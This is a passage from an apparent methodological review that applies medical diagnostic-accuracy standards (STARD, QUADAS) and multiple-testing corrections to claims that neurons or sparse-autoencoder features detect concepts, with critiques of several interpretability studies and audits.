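Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, used the maximum statistic to test neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on records of emergency department visits. They compared 192 neurons in each of 24 layers with up to 660 diagnostic categories, or up to about three million pairs. One score measured how strongly a neuron's activation was associated with a diagnosis, and another measured how far it favoured that diagnosis over others. They corrected each score with the maximum statistic, then combined the two with a Bonferroni correction. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significant. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Repeated visits by one patient, or passages from one document, could violate that assumption.

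**Knockoffs.** In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for sentiment features in an SAE trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, then followed four steps.

1. Generate an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without using the labels.
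2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 512 features and all 512 copies.
3. Compute W for each feature, the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If a feature adds no information, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Find the smallest cut-off t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

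The number of features with strongly negative W estimates how many useless features have equally large positive values. The procedure selected 129 features, so at most 11 had a W of −t or below.

A feature can miss the cut-off for lack of data, or detect sentiment well and still count as null because another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations therefore does not follow. The method also does not guarantee that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false, because that limit applies to the average over repeated studies. A more basic problem is that the copies came from a normal distribution, while SAE features are never negative and often exactly zero. Even the guarantee about the average therefore depends on how well a normal distribution approximates the features.

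**Sequential tests.** Researchers often add data until a result looks convincing, which invalidates an ordinary p-value. Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, avoids this problem with an *e-process*, a running score of the evidence that stays valid whenever the researcher stops. In a common construction, the score starts at 1. Each time the researcher runs the model with and without a feature, they multiply the score by a factor that averages at most 1 if removing the feature has no effect. If it has no effect, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes, however, that a conventional design can detect real effects more easily when researchers plan their interim checks in advance.

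To test many features at once, Khera uses a rule called e-BH. With K candidates and a target of 5%, the rule finds the largest k for which the k highest totals are all at least K/(0.05k), and selects those k candidates. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) explains that the rule works however the candidates depend on each other. Khera tested 89 features of GPT-2 on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The rule selected six, so each of those had a total of at least 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fitted the task.

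Knockoffs with a normal distribution selected no features on the same data. The cut-off rule may be part of the reason. If Khera used the same rule as Enkhbayar with a 5% target, the method had to select either at least 20 features or none, because the rule's numerator is at least 1.

None of these corrections shows that a unit is an accurate detector. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, an AUROC of 0.52 would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 units. Khera's test does not measure detection, because a feature could track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output.

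### SAEs trained on random networks

Another way to check a search is to run it where it should find nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT language model with random weights. Some of the many components of the model's activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5% level.

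A correction for multiple testing removes those correlations, but not effects that are well above chance and yet no larger than in a random network, such as a probe's ability to read sentiment from random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in its trained form and with weights randomised in several ways. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. They scored the interpretability of 100 features per SAE by a language model's AUROC on the marked-token test that Chen studied.

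In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the randomised networks' activations were also generally closer to the trained network's than to the control's. In the smallest model, the randomised networks had relatively low interpretability scores.

A random network still gives the same word the same starting activation each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "contract". The control removes this regularity. To measure how much features depended on single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low if one token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay lower in the randomised ones.

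A "contract" feature in a random network does detect the word, so its high score does not count against the detection claim. But because a random network can produce such a score, the score cannot establish that a network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues say their results do not mean that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The table gives results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. Single-feature accuracy is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the feature whose average activation best separates examples of a concept from other inputs. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

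| SAE | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They report that the baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for single-feature accuracy and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and picking the best one for each measure is itself a small search that favours the baselines. Their scores are close to those of the trained SAEs, but across all the layers and models tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 for editing.

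The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for detection claims because the encoder determines when a feature fires, and the two decoder baselines still use trained encoders. With a random encoder, single-feature accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. If the correlation is an accident of the test sample, it will not hold up on new inputs. But a feature's random direction may happen to lie near the direction that represents the concept. That feature would stay accurate on new inputs and would be a real detector, though probably a weak one.

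Beating a random baseline is also limited evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) paired each SAE feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when it fired, and accepted the pair if that token was more than four times as common as usual. None of the 16 artificial features passed this test. Using separate data, the study then removed each of the most strongly associated real features and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the paired token in particular. It did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of controls that were about equally active. The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the features did not show this effect.

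## What diagnostic reporting standards require and what interpretability papers report

Unless a paper describes its sample and reports the counts, readers can't recalculate a unit's PPV for another base rate or notice that its test inputs were too easy. Medical researchers' checklists for papers on diagnostic tests list both as items to report.

### STARD 2015 and STARD-AI

The main checklist is the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, or STARD. A group of researchers and journal editors published the first version in two dozen journals in 2003. For the current version, STARD 2015, Bossuyt and colleagues enlarged the group to 85 people, including journalists and research funders. The members proposed changes and endorsed them in a two-round web survey. A steering committee discussed the draft, and researchers, peer reviewers and editors tested it.

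The result is a one-page list of 30 items, arranged in the order of a scientific article. The group chose items that help a reader judge how biased a study might be and where its findings apply. Several items added in 2015 are meant to prevent exaggeration. Authors should now state their hypothesis, because a study without one is easy to interpret generously. They should also give their intended sample size, the study's registration number and where readers can find the full protocol.

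Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the list to tests that use AI. More than 240 people helped decide its content, and Sounderajah and colleagues count 18 new or modified items. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. Several of the additions concern problems that also affect units. Authors must state who labelled the data and how experienced they were (item 12), how the test was trained and validated (15b), whether the distribution of cases in the dataset matches the one expected in use (28), and how any outside dataset differs from the training data (29).

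The item on outside datasets matters because AI tests often do worse on new data. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 algorithms for reading medical scans lost some accuracy on outside data.

### Reporting and risk of bias

A paper can fully report a bad study. Kachmar and colleagues therefore ask separately whether readers can tell what the researchers did and whether the design or analysis could have distorted the result. STARD covers only the first question. For the second, reviewers of medical tests have mostly used QUADAS-2, a tool from 2011. The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* lists four domains, each with signalling questions that a reviewer answers with yes, no or unclear. The table adapts some of these questions to units.

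| QUADAS-2 domain | Question for a study of a unit |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the researchers sample inputs at random, or collect those with and without the concept separately? |
| Index test | Did they fix the activation threshold in advance? |
| Reference standard | Did the labellers judge the inputs without seeing the activations? |
| Flow and timing | Did every input get a label by the same method, and did every input enter the analysis? |

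A study can report its sample and labels clearly and still have a high risk of bias under QUADAS-2. For example, a paper might state that researchers labelled the 20 texts that most strongly activate a feature and assumed that the concept was absent from all texts that did not activate it. A reviewer would rate the risk of bias as high because nobody checked whether those other texts contained the concept.

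QUADAS-3 replaced this tool in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it. Reviewers first describe an ideal trial that would answer their question, then judge how far the real study departs from it. For the legal-text feature, the ideal trial might draw passages at random from one service's traffic, have two lawyers label them without seeing the activations, and use a threshold chosen on a separate set of passages.

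QUADAS-3 reviewers also judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. This suits interpretability research, where one paper often reports estimates of very different quality. For example, Kramár and colleagues' false-positive rate for ordinary short prompts is much better supported than their rate for hard-negative conversations, which appears to rest on only 61 cases.

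Risk-of-bias ratings depend on the reviewer and on how the reviewer adapts the assessment tool. Kachmar and colleagues cite one review of AI systems for detecting tooth decay that rated 11 of 42 studies at low risk in every QUADAS-2 domain, and another, using a modified tool, that rated 19 of 23 at low risk. The two reviews covered different sets of studies, so the gap may also reflect differences in study quality.

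QUADAS-2 does not address the particular problems of AI tests, so Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for an AI version in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*. Kachmar and colleagues found no final version at the end of September 2026.

### Items that carry over to units

Some STARD items, such as harm to patients from the test (item 25), have no obvious use here. The following items apply here with little change.

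| Topic | STARD 2015 item | STARD-AI item | What a paper on a unit would state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 3 | 3 | What the unit is for, such as explaining outputs or flagging requests |
| Sampling | 9 | 10 | Whether the inputs are a random sample, and from what source |
| Reference label | 10b, 11 | 16a, 16b | Who labelled the inputs, by what definition, and why the researchers chose that method |
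| Blinding | 13b | 17b | Whether the labellers could see the activations |
| Threshold | 12a | 15c | What activation counts as firing, why, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance |
| Sample size | 18 | 22 | How many inputs the researchers planned to test, and why |
| Exclusions | 15, 16, 19 | 19, 20, 24 | How many inputs or units they dropped, at which stage and why |
| Mix of cases | 21a, 21b | 26a, 26b | How obvious the examples of the concept are, and which hard negatives the sample contains |
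| Counts | 23 | 30 | All four cells of the two-by-two table |
| Precision | 24 | 31 | A confidence interval for each accuracy figure |
| Limits | 26 | 33 | Possible biases, and the inputs to which the figures apply |

*PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* distinguishes STARD items that would suit any study of patients from those specific to test accuracy. It lists items 3, 10b, 12, 13, 16 and 24 as examples of the latter, and all six are in the table.

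Most of these items take little space. For the legal-text feature, one sentence covers the counts and confidence intervals: the feature fired on 80 of 100 legal passages (sensitivity 80%, 95% confidence interval 71% to 87%) and on 90 of 900 others (specificity 90%, interval 88% to 92%). A reader can calculate every other measure except the AUROC from the four counts.

Planning the sample size takes a short calculation. If a unit's sensitivity is about 80%, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by roughly

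1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

where n is the number of inputs that contain the concept. Getting this down to five percentage points takes about 246 such inputs. If one passage in ten is legal, a random sample needs about 2,460 passages. At a base rate of 0.1% it needs about 246,000, and few researchers could afford to label that many. They would have to oversample likely cases and weight the results, and item 18 is a natural place to explain why.

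STARD 2015 has no item for the number of candidates the researchers searched, probably because a diagnostic study usually begins with a test already chosen. A unit picked from thousands may score well only by chance, and this becomes more likely as researchers search more units. Item 15b of STARD-AI, on how the researchers developed the test, would be a sensible place to report the number searched.

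### Six papers on units

The next table compares six papers from earlier sections with these items. *Network Dissection* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* are older landmarks, and the other four are more recent. For each paper, the table lists items reported in a useful form and one that a reader of diagnostic studies would want reported more fully. The entries are one reader's judgements about a small, hand-picked sample. They are not complete scores and cannot show how common each gap is in the field.

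| Paper | Reported in a useful form | Where a diagnostic reader would want more |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues (2017), *Network Dissection* | Reference label (10b): pixel-by-pixel annotations. Threshold (12a): top 0.5% of activations | Reason for the cut-off (12a): a later critic found the IoU limit of 0.04 unexplained |
| Templeton and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Reference label (10b): ratings by Claude 3 Opus on a defined scale from 0 to 3 | Counts (23): the ratings cover only texts on which the feature fired |
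| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) | Threshold (12a): set to flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception | Mix of cases (21b): the 1% does not apply to fiction, which probes of this type often flag |
| Tian and colleagues (2025) | Blinding (13b): raters did not know where texts came from. Exclusions (19): 2,061 of 10,000 features passed the filters | Precision (24): about ten texts per feature |
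| Kramár and colleagues (2026) | Intended use (3): catching requests for help with cyberattacks. Mix of cases (21a, 21b): separate error rates for nine kinds of input | Precision (24): some kinds of input have few cases, so each rate needs its own interval |
| Gao (2026) | Threshold (12a): locked in advance. Sample size (18): a planned minimum of 40 harmful cases. Counts (23): for example, 14 false alarms in 75 cases | Limits (26): false alarms ran at nearly twice the target, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold |

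Templeton and colleagues' ratings fall in the top row of the two-by-two table, and Tian and colleagues' generated texts fall in the left column. Neither set is enough to calculate specificity, and readers cannot combine the two because they come from different features in different models.

The papers about alarms generally come closest to a diagnostic report, probably because of how the alarms are meant to be used. Someone who plans to install an alarm has to decide how many false positives are tolerable, which gives a reason for the threshold, and has to know what traffic the alarm will monitor, which identifies the population to sample. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, so they had less need to justify their threshold for any single unit.

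Gao's planned minimum shows why item 18 is useful. It lets readers see that the main test fell two cases short and that Gao did not simply stop collecting cases when the result looked good.

### Audits of interpretability research

Nobody appears to have scored a larger set of interpretability papers against STARD. Three audits from 2026 examined related questions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of claims with the evidence for them. They used computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. On the lowest rung, a study shows that two things occur together; on the middle rung, that changing one changes the other; and on the top rung, what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the model had been different.

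The annotators assigned each of 186 claims from 50 papers one rung for its evidence and one for its wording. For roughly half the claims, a reader could take the wording as stronger than the evidence. For example, researchers might use a probe to show that a concept can be read from a layer, then write that the layer "encodes" it.

Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study and attribute the mismatches to unsettled terminology more than to unreliable findings. They assigned rungs partly by the verbs used, and some researchers may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode the concept. The annotators rated their confidence in each judgement, and their agreement on those ratings was close to chance.

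A detection claim is the weakest kind of claim, so a well-run accuracy study can fully support it. The same study would not support the claim that the legal-text feature "controls" how the model writes contracts.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a different paper with the same main title, checked whether ten well-known papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. A causal claim follows from an experiment only under certain conditions. For instance, if switching off a feature changes the output, that feature is the mechanism only if switching it off did not affect the output through some other route. Lin and Liu argue that authors should list such conditions, as economists do.

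None of the ten papers had a section for its assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did not state them. Five papers used a measure of success, such as interpretability or the effect of removing a component, in place of the missing assumptions, and three more partly did so. Lin and Liu do not present the counts as estimates for the whole field, because they chose the papers deliberately and one person did all the coding.

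Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and the coders again found no section on assumptions. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because they read only the titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show whether the body of a paper had such a section. The coders also agreed only modestly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measure of success for assumptions, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements.

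In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a study, reruns its code and works through a list of yes-or-no checks, and applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Missing statistical significance was the most common failure among the checks on whether a project's claims matched its evidence. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, often because the code would not run.

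These rates are weak evidence about published papers, because AI research agents produced 20 of the 30 projects. The scoring was also strict, since the evaluating agent went through each project three times and a single failed run counted as a failure. Three of the researchers checked the results by hand, with one person per project, and agreed with the agent more than 80% of the time.

Rerunning the code exposed an omission that a checklist alone could have missed. In one AI-written project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a simplified circuit and the full model. It did not mention that the code had used only the first 20 examples, so readers could not know that most of the data was missing. The correlation on the full dataset was higher, at 0.72. Bai and colleagues found that their agent agreed with human judges far less often when it could not run code.

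### Whether checklists improve reporting

In medicine, reporting improved a little after STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which papers reported an average of 1.4 more items (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2) after the 2003 checklist appeared. That checklist had 25 items, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, so the gain was about 6% of the list. Bossuyt and colleagues describe reporting as still far from optimal.

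A comparison of papers published before and after 2003 cannot separate the effect of the STARD checklist from other changes in publishing. Comparisons between journals have a similar weakness, because careful editors may be more likely to adopt a checklist. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) cites a study of radiology papers in which adherence was better in journals that had adopted STARD, but also in journals with a higher impact factor.

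Many authors do not use the checklist. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of emergency ultrasound, only five of which cited STARD in their methods. On average, the studies reported 19.7 of the 30 items. All 74 named a measure of accuracy, and 97% gave their eligibility criteria.

McGenity and colleagues studied a field closer to interpretability, AI systems for pathology. They scored 51 abstracts from two 2019 conferences against an 11-item version of STARD for abstracts. On average, the abstracts reported 5.8 of the 11 items.

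| Item | Abstracts that reported it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Study objectives | 51 |
| Both the index test and the reference standard | 35 |
| Numbers with and without the condition | 28 |
| Accuracy together with its precision | 8 |
| How the researchers sampled the cases | 8 |
| Registration | 0 |

Together, the abstracts used 30 different performance measures. Overall accuracy was the most common, appearing in 30 abstracts, while only 10 gave sensitivity and 11 gave specificity. A feature that never fires can have higher overall accuracy than the legal-text feature.

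Neither conference had asked authors to use the checklist, so these results show what authors leave out without prompting. Abstracts are also short, although the abstract checklist's developers showed that all 11 items fit into the usual 200 to 300 words.

Requiring a checklist creates problems. Kachmar and colleagues report that authors often declared they had followed CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, without supplying a completed copy. Reviewers also turned it into a score, which its developers had not intended. A score is misleading because a paper loses as much for omitting its funding as for omitting its counts. The form in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* makes empty declarations harder because authors state where each item appears in the paper or why they left it out.

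### Proposals for interpretability guidelines

Several groups proposed guidelines for interpretability in 2026. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from a case where two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made the two studies impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a shared website where researchers post criticisms, failed replications and results too small for a paper. Practices that prove useful there would gradually become guidelines.

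Some recommendations for interpretability research overlap with the items in diagnostic reporting standards. Researchers should test on random samples or complete datasets instead of favourable examples, report negative cases, and run their methods on random baselines. For SAE features, they should also measure recall, which feature absorption can lower.

Lin and Liu propose that every abstract state whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports only an association. Papers with causal claims would also list their assumptions, test or examine at least one, and explain what follows if it fails. Most of these requirements would not apply to a plain detection claim. But detection claims also rest on assumptions, such as that the labels are correct and that the unit and the labeller err independently. The STARD items on reference standards make some of these assumptions explicit. *Understanding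 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a broader framework with five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims.

The main objection is that authors will treat any such list as a formality. Lin and Liu concede that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They would keep the requirements minimal and open to revision because researchers still disagree about good practice.

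The objection that reporting takes too much work is weaker for most of the items in the table of STARD topics. Researchers already know what threshold they used, how they chose their inputs and how many units they searched, so they can report these facts in a few sentences. Full counts take more work because somebody has to label inputs on which the unit did not fire.

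## Where the comparison with medical tests fails

A blood test is built to detect a disease, whereas a neuron or SAE feature is a working part of a network. The unit's accuracy as a detector may therefore be the wrong thing to measure, because a paper could report every STARD item without showing whether the network uses it.

### Effects on the output

If a feature fires on all legal text and nothing else, but no later part of the network responds to it, the feature does not help explain what the model writes. A network can also work well with units that detect very little.

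Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image networks with an added term in the training objective that raised or lowered the average selectivity of their units. They measured selectivity with almost the same formula as CCMAS, comparing a unit's mean activation on one class with its mean on the others. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Raising selectivity above its natural level quickly ruined accuracy. High accuracy therefore did not require units to be as selective as they normally are. But these networks were trained with the altered objective, so a selective unit in an ordinary network may still be important.

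Researchers often choose SAE features whose activations correlate with some behaviour, then edit them to change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such correlations generally cannot determine the size, or even the direction, of an edit's effect. Suppose two activations, a and b, are equal on every natural input, and the output depends only on b. A regression of the output on a predicts that raising a by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising a alone doesn't change the output, and testing more natural inputs wouldn't reveal this because a and b are equal on all of them.

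Guo and colleagues switched off single features in four models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions. One came from a linear probe fitted to natural prompts, and the other from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. Among features that had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicted no change for the many features that never fired on the final token, the only one it read.

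A feature can also affect the output in a way that its name does not suggest. *From Input to Output* examined 215 features of Gemma 2 2B with good descriptions of both their activating inputs and their effect on the output. For 70.7% of them, the two descriptions named different concepts. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, and another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". However, the 70.7% includes a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes words like "statutes" and "enacted", which most people would call the same topic. Only 7% of the features had no established connection between the two concepts.

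The difference between detecting a pattern and affecting the output matters for steering, which means changing activations to influence what a model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few features scored high on both. Removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

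None of this refutes a detection claim, because a marker does not have to be a cause. PSA helps doctors find prostate cancer, but lowering a man's PSA would not treat it. A probe is an even clearer case, since it can detect a concept accurately even though nothing in the network uses its output. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for brains, between whether a neural response carries information about something and whether the brain uses that information. The best evidence of use comes from experiments that alter the response directly. For example, stimulating certain neurons in monkeys shifts the direction of motion that the animals report.

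Researchers can claim that a unit detects a concept without intervening on the model, but they need an intervention to claim that the model uses the feature. Joshi and colleagues found that researchers often blur this distinction. Guo and colleagues still consider activation-based scores useful for finding candidates to test.

### Concepts spread over several units

The networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained to have low selectivity still classified photographs well, so combinations of units must have carried the information needed to classify them. A unit that seems useless for detecting a concept alone may detect it very accurately when combined with another unit.

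Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a scale x from 0 to 10, and the concept is present between 4 and 6. Unit A has the activation max(0, x − 4) and unit B has max(0, 6 − x). Each fires on every input with the concept and on half of the others, so its PPV is 33%. Each also has an AUROC of 0.5. Unit A, for instance, activates more strongly on inputs with the concept than on inputs with x < 4, but less strongly than on inputs with x > 6. The two units fire together only when the concept is present, but a search that ranked single units by AUROC would discard them both.

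Zhang and colleagues looked for such combinations in SAEs trained on photographs from ten classes and on review sentences labeled with one of five star ratings. For each of these 15 concepts, they ranked the features by F1 and counted a detection only when all of the top N features fired, with N up to 20. They then measured the joint detector's F1 on test data.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Among standard (ReLU) SAEs | 13 of 15 concepts had their highest F1 with several features |
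| Among ReLU and TopK SAEs together | 12 of 15 concepts had their highest F1 with one TopK feature |

The two counts are compatible, because a combination can be the best option among ReLU SAEs and still score lower than a single TopK feature. Some combinations brought large gains, such as the five ReLU features that raised the F1 for tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. Zhang and colleagues appear to have chosen N by its score on the test data, which gives combinations 19 chances to beat a single feature's one score. This could slightly inflate the count of 13, but it makes the count of 12 more impressive. A single TopK feature may do well because its activation already depends on the scores of all the other features.

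Requiring every feature to fire can raise PPV but never sensitivity. If an SAE has separate features for contracts, statutes and case law, a legal-text detector must instead count a detection when any of them fires. This catches more legal text but also produces the false positives of all three features.

Diagnostic standards apply easily to both rules, since each produces a single result that researchers can test like any other. Medical researchers evaluate panels of blood markers in the same way. The main drawback is a larger search. There are about 10^19 ways to choose five features from 16,384, so a researcher who searches freely among these combinations needs new test data even more.

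A poor score still refutes the claim that one particular feature detects legal text, but the network could represent it across several features that nobody tested together. If a group of features does detect legal text well, that does not justify calling any one of them the "legal text" feature.

### The model's concept and the human one

A two-by-two table also reduces a graded activation to yes or no. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* includes the resulting loss of information among its lessons for doctors from information theory. For the legal-text feature, the uncertainty about whether a passage is legal is 0.47 bits before anyone looks at the activation. Knowing whether the activation is strong, weak or zero removes 0.20 bits on average, compared with 0.16 for knowing only whether the feature fired. Researchers can avoid this loss by reporting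 a likelihood ratio for each level of activation, which for this feature would be 50 for strong, 3.3 for weak and 0.22 for zero.

A more serious problem is that the network may use different concepts from people. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) considers this probable, and it would make human descriptions of features poor predictors of when they fire. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and they suggest that such features detect something like a letter near the start of a word. Firing on "listBox" is a false positive for the human concept but may be correct for the model's.

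Sometimes the label is wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. In CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of the feature's apparent false positives did look ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases.

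On the sentences whose labels the vote contradicted, the feature agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. This is weak evidence that the feature is better, because a detector that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0% on those sentences, while a coin toss would score 50%. The ordinary probe also led the researchers to mislabelled sentences, so finding them did not require an SAE.

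Neuroscientists have long had to work out what a cell responds to without knowing in advance. Pohl and colleagues define three measures for this. In their notation, s is the property of interest, r is the neural response, n is any other property, I is shared information and H is uncertainty.

- Sensitivity is I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the property that the response removes.
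- Specificity is I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that the property explains.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). It equals 1 if the other property has no influence on the response once the property of interest is fixed.

Pohl and colleagues warn readers not to confuse sensitivity and specificity, as used for features, with the diagnostic measures of the same names. For the legal-text feature with three levels of activation, the feature sensitivity is 43% and the feature specificity is 25%. If any activation counts as firing, the diagnostic sensitivity is 80% and the diagnostic specificity is 90%.

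Invariance is the most useful addition, because it can distinguish the named concept from a related one. In Pohl and colleagues' example, a brain response seems to represent the ripeness of apples but may only track redness. An experimenter can check by using apples that stay green when ripe. Similarly, a researcher could test the legal-text feature on legal advice in casual English. Kantamneni and colleagues ran such a test on a feature for mentions of "living room". The feature's AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, so it detects an English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

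Appealing to the model's own concepts risks making a detection claim that no result could count against. If the concept is defined as whatever activates the unit, PPV and sensitivity are both automatically 100%. Philosophers face a related question about what makes a mental state represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the distinction between correct and incorrect representation arguably central. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with a proposal that a network represents a property only if it could also misrepresent it, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. Whichever view is right, a detection claim must allow for error, because otherwise there is no accuracy to measure.

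Researchers who suspect that a unit has the wrong name should therefore choose a new name and test it on new inputs. If they suspect the labels, they should recheck both the false positives and the inputs on which the unit did not fire. Suppose blinded readers decide that 30 of the legal-text feature's 90 false positives are legal text after all. Correcting only those labels raises PPV from 47% to 65% and sensitivity from 80% to 85%. But if the readers also find 50 legal passages that were not labelled as legal among the 810 inputs on which the feature did not fire, sensitivity falls to 61%.

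A claim about a human concept still depends on human judgements of that concept. A unit that doesn't match those judgements may detect something close to the concept, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Even a perfect detector may be useless. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* notes that a blood test for Lyme disease adds nothing if doctors would treat the patient the same way whatever the result. An imperfect test can be valuable if it leads to better treatment. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a framework with six levels of evidence for a test, in which accuracy is the second. Higher levels concern whether the result changes the doctor's thinking, the treatment and the patient's health.

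The value of a test also depends on what the doctor already knows, as *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* explains. To measure what a new marker adds to established ones, *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* compares predictions from the established markers alone with predictions from the established and new markers together. Comparing the new marker directly with the established ones would not measure this.

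Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. Each SAE probe used a small number of features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, that used the model's activations directly. To simulate a researcher choosing a method for each task, they picked the one that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the standard methods available and once with SAE probes added.

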